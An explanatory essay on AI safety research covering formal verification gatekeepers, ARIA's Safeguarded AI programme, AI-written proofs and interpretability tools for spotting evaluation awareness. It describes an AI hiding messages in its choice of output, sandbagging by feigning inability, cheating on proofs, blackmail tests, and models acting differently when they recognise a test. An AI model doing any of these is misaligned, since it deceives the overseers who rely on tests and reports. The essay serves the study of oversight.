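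The specification for the compression program has a gap as well. The text "aaa" could become a3, a1 a2, a2 a1 or a1 a1 a1, all of which decode correctly. An AI could use its choice among the four to hide a two-bit message. The user can close this gap by requiring that every count be positive and that neighbouring pairs have different letters, which leaves only one valid encoding for each text. When a specification permits a single answer, the AI can either give that answer or fail to, with almost no room to add anything else. But few useful tasks have a single right answer, and even here the AI could write the encoder's code in many different ways.

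### Modelling the physical and human world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of approaches but thinks its advocates claim too much. One of his objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) is that model weights are far too large to reason about. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking the model's output instead of the weights. But he thinks guaranteed safe AI then only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

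His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson, another critic, adds that nobody could gather the data about the present state of the world needed for a precise prediction.

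Dickson's point has less force if the model doesn't need to be precise. The battery's verifier only had to assume an upper limit on the household's energy use, not predict it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of model, which errs on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen.

The limit might still be wrong. Suppose someone plugs in an electric car and the household starts using 7 kWh an hour while the battery is selling another 2. A battery that started at 5 kWh would fall below the 1 kWh minimum after about 27 minutes. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis for ARIA, includes a safeguard for such cases. A monitor compares what is happening with what the world model allows, and a backup controller takes over if the two don't match. If the monitor reads the meter every minute, the backup controller has plenty of time to stop the sale and start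 buying.

These answers work for the battery because people know roughly how batteries behave, and because a battery drains slowly enough for someone to intervene. They don't work for the DNA proposal. Under a cautious model of human biology, any sequence with unknown effects would count as possibly harmful, so the machine would refuse nearly everything new. The manufacturer could instead verify that a sequence doesn't match any on a list of known dangerous ones, which is useful but much weaker than verifying that the DNA is safe. A backup controller also can't help once a pathogen has been released.

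The same problem arises with people, because the effects of a chatbot's advice depend on how the reader reacts, and nobody has a mathematical model of human psychology that could put limits on those reactions. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that nobody should talk directly to an AI capable of exploiting human psychology. They would isolate such a system and release only answers that a verifier can check. This is a coherent plan for using a dangerous system, but it gives up open-ended conversation, which is what most people now use AI for. It is an open question how much valuable work the system could still do.

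Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would accept the restriction, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best. He argues that a tool that only answers questions wouldn't stay limited to that either, since anyone can ask it which action to take next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat. His objection is about whether everyone would use a gatekeeper, so showing that one works doesn't answer it.

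### Who checks the specification?

A safety specification can name a set of outcomes to avoid, as the battery's did, and leave the AI to pursue its task within those limits, so it doesn't have to capture everything people value. Ammann suggests, for example, setting an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A written specification also lets outsiders see what the developer has asked for, which they can't do when a model has learned its standards from examples.

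People can read a specification and still miss the errors in it. In February 2026, CE Labs, the company behind a verified cryptographic library called libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company, then reported three bugs. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys, and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. This is a critic's own account, but a proof checker can be expected to miss errors like the first two. ML-KEM is also a mathematical procedure with a published standard, while someone who has to specify what counts as harm has nothing comparable to copy from.

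Ammann accepts that the problem grows as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because trust then depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme therefore funds tools that help people review them, for instance by identifying edge cases and counterexamples. Another part deals with whose preferences a specification should reflect. Better tools can help a reviewer notice that a battery's limits are wrong, but they can't determine how much risk her neighbours should have to accept.

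### What AI systems can now prove

For decades, the strongest practical objection to formal verification was the labor it required. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified components, including seL4, on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. The components withstood sustained attack by expert hackers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, told defence contractors in 2025 that formal methods were "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption", as Daigle (2025) reports in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*. But the effort of verification still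 rose steeply with the size of the system. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI predicted that AI would reduce this effort, while Dickson doubted that this would happen soon enough to matter.

For software, the advocates have turned out to be right. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of verifying cryptographic code from scratch at a few dollars per line, though the cost varies widely by algorithm and model. At that rate, verifying 9,300 lines would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the rate may not hold for an operating system, which is a different kind of program. The researchers also compared three general-purpose models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on seven hard proofs. They estimate that each proof would take a person hours to write and run to hundreds of lines. They found that the models still try to cheat,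 but that Lean catches most errors.

Other teams have had similar success with different tools:

- In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software that runs directly on a processor without an operating system. The proving tool confirmed 49,280 separate statements about the code. The researchers also ran 1,600 tests.
- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert into Lean in six weeks. The agents had an existing verified compiler to work from, so this isn't directly comparable with the original six person-years.

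The largest result so far came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified core parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote proofs that cover the compiled program, meaning the instructions the processor carries out, so they would expose errors introduced by the compiler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the instructions match it.

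The researchers also tested whether the system could tell secure code from insecure code. They put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. It found no new vulnerabilities in the current version.

The proof doesn't establish that Signal is safe, although Tom's Hardware concluded that it is. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. The researchers assumed that the basic cryptographic components work, and they didn't verify the whole app or the phone it runs on. They also benefited from earlier verification by the Signal Foundation, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Google hasn't said what the project cost.

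Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that he told Wired this would be like letting it sit exams it had written itself. People can review 26,000 lines with a lot of work, but they can't feasibly review 6.5 million, and the checker makes that unnecessary.

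In mathematics, AI systems have moved from competition problems to open ones in two years. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that the two systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, has resolved long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Engineer News (2026) reports that it resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Success rates of 3% and 9% are quite useful when a computer can check every attempt, though they would be impractical if a person had to.

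In all these tasks, people could say precisely what they wanted before the AI started. The results answer the objection about cost for such tasks. They are much weaker evidence that AI can build trustworthy models of a power grid or a hospital, where writing proofs is only part of the work.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA had to bet on how fast AI would improve at this work. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

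ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI had three parts. Mathematicians and engineers would create the languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. A machine-learning team would then develop AI that could use these tools, and other teams would apply the results to practical problems. The *Safeguarded AI* project page lists 22 theory projects in the first part. Nine teams joined the third part in April 2025. One is developing AI to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

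For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation. It first offered smaller grants to up to five teams, which had three and a half months to develop full proposals. Applications for the large grant were due by 1 October 2025, but ARIA never awarded it.

Dalrymple explained why in an interview that ARIA published that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive without it, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody, and its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says he hadn't thought of stopping so close to the deadline.

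In the terms of the earlier table, ARIA had been about to fund a substitute for something AI companies were already building. It therefore moved the £18 million into tools, which are a complement because they become more valuable as the models that use them improve. Dalrymple also expects this safety programme to help improve the models, because AI companies are looking for difficult training tasks and a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat.

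For software, the evidence from 2026 supports this decision. General-purpose models proved cryptographic code correct for a few dollars per line, and they were developed without ARIA's £18 million. The staged process also helped, because ARIA had paid only for proposals and could change its mind before committing most of the money.

Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gives a second reason for the change of course in the 2026 thesis: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Agreement matters because even a perfect gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI system that someone else runs without one. ARIA made a related argument when it cancelled the next round of funding for applications such as power grids. According to its programme page, the plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and the pace of progress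 had shown this to be false.

The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, whatever AI the attacker is using. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. It planned to fund three to six teams, at £2.5–3.5 million each, to build important pieces of software with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the red team because a specification may be incomplete, or an attack may come by a route nobody considered.

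By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page doesn't yet include red-team results for any of them. The call remains open, with quarterly reviews of new proposals, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

Even successful verification would leave much of the problem unsolved. ARIA argues for verification only against attacks that exploit how code behaves, and cites an estimate that these account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from methods like tricking employees or tampering with suppliers. For attacks that exploit code, ARIA has found work that can go ahead without advances in interpretability, partly by giving up, for now, on the more ambitious goal of changing how the world deploys powerful AI.

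### A verified program doesn't show that its author is safe

DeepMind's proof is about libsignal and contains no information about Gemini, the model that wrote it. The checker would have accepted the same proof from a mathematician, a different AI or a secretly misaligned model.

A model that can work out every way a program might behave can help attackers break into insecure software as well as help developers prove that their software is secure. ARIA's call for proposals notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

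A checker also examines only what the model submits. An agent could copy a password while writing a flawless program. A hostile model could also do damage without violating the specification. The rule for the compression program contains no time limit, so an encoder that takes a year to process one particular text would pass. Or the model could write good proofs for unimportant software and claim to be unable to prove anything about the software that matters. The checker could not distinguish this from a lack of ability.

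People may also rely on the model for more than proofs. In the Signal project, AI agents audited the work and picked out the 1% of the codebase that needed human review. Lean checked the proofs in the rest, but a dishonest agent could have steered the reviewers away from a misleading definition. Ammann lists this kind of dependence among the programme's open questions. The programme aims to use AI's help without trusting it blindly, but she writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

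Developers can limit some of these dangers by running the model inside verified software that restricts which files and networks it can reach. This works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the restrictions cover every route out. But the model is only useful if people read its answers, and most of those answers won't come with a proof. To know whether the model would deceive them, people need evidence from its behaviour or from its weights and activations.

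## Is the study of model internals mature enough to build tools on?

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model will blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it, and the model never does. The result is reassuring only if the model hadn't noticed that the engineer was fictional. Developers usually have another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

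Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people shouldn't remain so ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he believed interpretability had to advance quickly to be ready in time. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

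Whether the methods are good enough depends on how people want to use them. One use is to suggest hypotheses, such as that a model recognized it was being tested. Even an unreliable method can do this well if people can check its suggestions by other means, just as an unreliable proof-writer is useful when paired with a proof checker. A much harder use is to certify that a model has no hidden aims because the method found none. This requires a method that finds every hidden aim, since checking its findings would not reveal any it missed.

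### Probes and steering

A probe scores a model's activations for a single concept, and testing one requires correctly labeled examples. Nobody has such labels for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can record which prompts came from a test, but the model may mistake a test for an ordinary request, or the reverse. They can also fit the probe on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", but the probe may then detect statements about testing and miss a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

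Steering takes in activations and a direction, and gives out changed behaviour. To find the direction, a researcher can run the model on a prompt that describes a test and a matched prompt that doesn't, then subtract one set of activations from the other:

v = h(test) − h(no test)

While the model writes its answer, she adds a multiple of v to its activations. A negative multiple should make the model act as if nobody were testing it.

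Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Subtracting the direction raised the rate to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025. The model had apparently been passing the tests because it recognised them as tests.

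Steering gives evidence about causes, which a probe doesn't. But subtracting a direction may do more than the researcher intended. If it also made Sonnet 4.5 more careless, some of the 8% would be due to carelessness. Researchers often compare the effect with that of subtracting a random direction of the same size. This shows that the chosen direction matters, but not that it affects only the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

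### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Probes and steering require someone to choose the concept in advance. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find concepts nobody had thought of. An autoencoder takes in an activation h and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction, or "feature", is present. For a sentence about rain in Paris, the sum might be 3 × "rain" + 2 × "Paris", plus an error. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the f's at zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and other researchers have since applied the method to the largest models.

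The features come without names, so a person or another model looks at the text that activates a feature most strongly and guesses what the passages have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this the stage where the process becomes less reliable. Researchers test a label by whether it predicts when the feature will be active in other text. The label "rain" could pass this test on weather reports even if the feature were also active in text about funerals. This process also doesn't label anything contained in the error.

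Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but couldn't tell how much an improvement mattered. It learned much more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Features also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, and in the Sonnet 4.5 case they did no better than a direction from a single pair of prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for. Researchers used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or place.

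Circuit tracing takes one prompt and its response and produces a graph of how features influenced one another and the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting graph. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model was still processing the question, so the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. That feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

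Researchers can test an attribution graph by suppressing one of its features in the model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. A graph can still mislead, because its features may be inaccurate or mislabeled and it covers only one response. It may also be too complicated to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

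### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 avoid the labelling step by producing words directly. The simpler is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either next or later.

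To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the model's final activations. This depends on the context, so they average it over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. They then compute

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word or word fragment. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that early layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one.

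When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the top words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the response. In some safety tests, the top words included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations of these words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that such words are part of a small set of representations that the model uses for silent reasoning. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in people, though they take no position on whether models experience anything. When they suppressed this part of the model's activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

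The best evidence comes from questions with a hidden middle step. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model has to get from champagne to France and then to Paris, though "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers found that swapping a middle step like this for another changes the final answer, as it should if the model is using that step.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, considered another explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The model might represent a general Frenchness that leads to both "France" and "Paris", without reasoning from one to the other. In that case, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well, but swapping the country worked much better in the layers that matter. Nanda reproduced the core results on the open-weight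 model Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts. Another attempt, on the much older and smaller GPT-2, failed.

In a review that Anthropic invited, Nanda is enthusiastic about the science but more reserved about the tool. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help with any given investigation. It can't directly represent a concept that takes several word fragments to write, and its output from roughly the first third of the model's layers is mostly noise. However, Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough to build it. The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may be modest in practice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both on Minerva-7B to find prompts where the model suppressed an answer. In the most informative layers, the J-lens found 25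 such prompts and the logit lens found 21.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, takes in an activation and gives out a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models. One turns the activation h into a text z, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from z alone. Training adjusts both to reduce

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

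NLAs have produced some useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user, often well before anything in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

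The researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into an activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and steered the model with the difference between the activations for the two descriptions. Many responses then featured a mouse or a house, although the steering worked only about half the time.

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, it never mentioned a test in writing. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic lowered measured awareness or left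 it unchanged.

These comparisons suggest that NLAs detect something real, but the method also missed an obvious case. On the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these written remarks. Sampling fifty points in a long response can easily miss a short passage, but even descriptions of activations right next to the remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

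NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if the NLA repeats it at several points in the text. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a model suspected something. The error rate for claims about a model's thoughts is therefore unknown.

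The training objective for an NLA doesn't require its descriptions to explain anything. In principle, a description could identify an activation without revealing what it represents, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without revealing what it is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's experiment with a similar system. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

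More training doesn't necessarily fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions at first became more informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a passage of prose was written, then became less so. Briefly rewarding true claims about the text at the end of training substantially reduced false ones, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged.

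Activation oracles, a related method, take an activation and a question about it and produce an answer. That answer can be a guess based on the question, so if someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted description that mentions Russian. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but reports that they still hallucinate frequently.

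### Testing the methods against known answers

Donnelly and colleagues found a way to get the missing labels for evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the symbol as a label for whether the model had apparently recognised a test, and check whether interpretability methods could predict this from earlier activations.

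The symbol behaved roughly as intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A system prompt stating that the model was under evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94%. With a system prompt stating the opposite, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset tested this way.

The researchers then tested ten probes, 22 ways of reading the J-lens, and activation oracles. They scored each method by how often it gives a higher score to a random prompt that produced the symbol than to a random one that didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The best version of each method had these scores:

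| Method | Ordinary chats | Reasoning puzzles | Evaluation-awareness benchmark | Evaluation triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| J-lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

None of the methods clearly beat guessing on the last of the four datasets. The medians probably overstate performance a little, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results. However, the study used a single model with an artificial habit, and the symbol mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The researchers didn't test NLAs, and they built the methods on the original model, so a method fitted to the retrained one might do better.

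Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether the tools reveal why a model behaves as it does. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually said 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled the model, since the error fell from 26 responses out of 30 to 1 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

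The researchers collected many such experiments, gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders made the agent no more accurate than the conversation alone. The researchers tried agents from three companies and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how the agent used the tools, without success. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases.

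Several of these researchers had helped develop the tools, so this isn't an outside check, but they had little reason to want a negative result. The experiment leaves out steering and other interventions. Running an edited prompt is also easier than predicting its effect, so nobody needs a tool to make that prediction. The finding matters because an investigator who reads "grader" or "test" in a description will be tempted to treat it as the reason for what the model did.

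Other results are more encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. Its guesses were usually more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from the model's direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test may not reveal much about the most capable models.

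Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to compare models before and after extra training. The NLAs' descriptions could reveal the purpose of the extra training before the model generated any text. NLAs beat a black-box baseline at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, but they did not beat the best existing methods.

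However, deliberately trained behaviours may be misleadingly easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can read. A harmful aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a clear trace.

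### From suggesting to certifying

All of these methods can suggest hypotheses, and some can also help test them:

| Method | Good enough for now | Main obstacle to certifying a model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Flagging cases similar to those it was fitted on | Nobody has reliable labels for hidden beliefs and aims |
| Steering | Testing whether a suspected concept affects behaviour | The direction may have side effects |
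| Sparse autoencoder | Suggesting concepts nobody was looking for | Its dictionary has gaps and uncertain labels |
| Circuit tracing | Explaining a single response, if interventions confirm the graph | It often gives no clear answer and doesn't cover other responses |
| J-lens | Suggesting what the model is silently considering | It misses concepts and gives false positives |
| NLA | Suggesting explanations, especially through recurring themes | Its claims about a model's thoughts have an unknown error rate |
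| Activation oracle | Suggesting answers to open-ended questions | It may guess from the question |

The rigged tool case shows how the methods can work together. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had calculated 491 in advance, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user, though someone who had read only the descriptions might have thought it was lying.

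Certification would require much more evidence. To be 95% confident that its method misses fewer than 1% of models with hidden aims, a company would have to test it on at least 299 models with known hidden aims and catch every one. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching 299 in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The test models would also have to resemble the ones the company is worried about, and nobody has such a collection.

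A narrower certificate is more realistic. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with a weapon, have people label them, and measure how many a probe misses. The result would hold for similar requests, and the developer would need to repeat the test when the model or its users changed. Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems lies between this and a guarantee that nothing is wrong. Reaching it in 2027 would take large improvements, since the best methods are often little better than chance at detecting something as basic as whether a model has recognised an exam question.

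### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also wanted research that would produce useful results within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI was only two to five years away. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

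*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a team that now starts from a practical problem and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and develops new ones only if those fail. Subtracting one direction from Sonnet 4.5 exposed a broken safety test, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The paper treats ambitious work as one bet among several, without calling for it to stop, and recommends judging it by results on tasks.

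Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can follow. They would rather study and control a model's representations of broad concepts like honesty than trace individual neurons and circuits. The structureless noise in the compact-proofs experiment supports their pessimism about complete explanations, but it doesn't show that every partial explanation is useless. The France and Paris experiments are fairly good evidence that researchers can identify some of the steps in a large model's reasoning.

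Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that two models can behave identically in every test for different reasons, and that knowing the mechanism would help people tell an honest model from a scheming one. He also expects deep understanding to carry over better to future systems than methods tuned to current ones. And he thinks researchers can measure their progress toward the ambitious goal. If they claim that a small circuit performs a task, they can switch off the rest of the model and check whether it still performs the task.

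Gao and his colleagues trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they found circuits small enough to understand fully. These models need vastly more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, so the result is far from an explanation of a leading chatbot.

By 2026, methods that use a model's internals took substantial resources and had to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. The pragmatic approach then faced its own objection, that if researchers keep only what beats a baseline, they may drop work that would have taught them how models function and keep tools that raise a score without explaining anything. NLAs are clearly open to this objection because one opaque model is describing another, and nobody can trace a given sentence to a particular part of the activation.

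DeepMind's team partly answers this by suggesting tasks that themselves test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The tests by Karvonen and colleagues are of this kind, and they exposed a weakness in NLAs that good reconstruction scores had hidden. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found a similar gap when researchers tried to reproduce the effect of a changed prompt by editing a model's activations. Edits trained to match the output recovered 48% of the change in output, while edits that matched the activations more closely recovered only 20%.

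The objection is more convincing when the baseline depends on the model's honesty. Reading the conversation is a good way to predict what today's models will do, partly because they usually don't hide their reasons. A method that adds nothing to those predictions could still be the only one that works on a model that hides its reasons. Researchers who drop every method that predicts worse than reading the conversation would select for tools that work on honest models.

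## What do auditors gain from looking inside a model?

A developer can fairly easily let an auditor send prompts to a model and read its answers. Giving her the weights and activations is harder and riskier, because the developer has to build a secure way to do it and somebody might steal the model. The extra access is worthwhile only if it reveals problems that prompts would have missed. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting secrets in models and counting how often auditors find them.

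### The argument for white-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. At the time, outside auditors of leading models were known to get little else. A model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can show that a failure exists by finding it, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether the model is fine or she tried the wrong inputs. A developer who knows her tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

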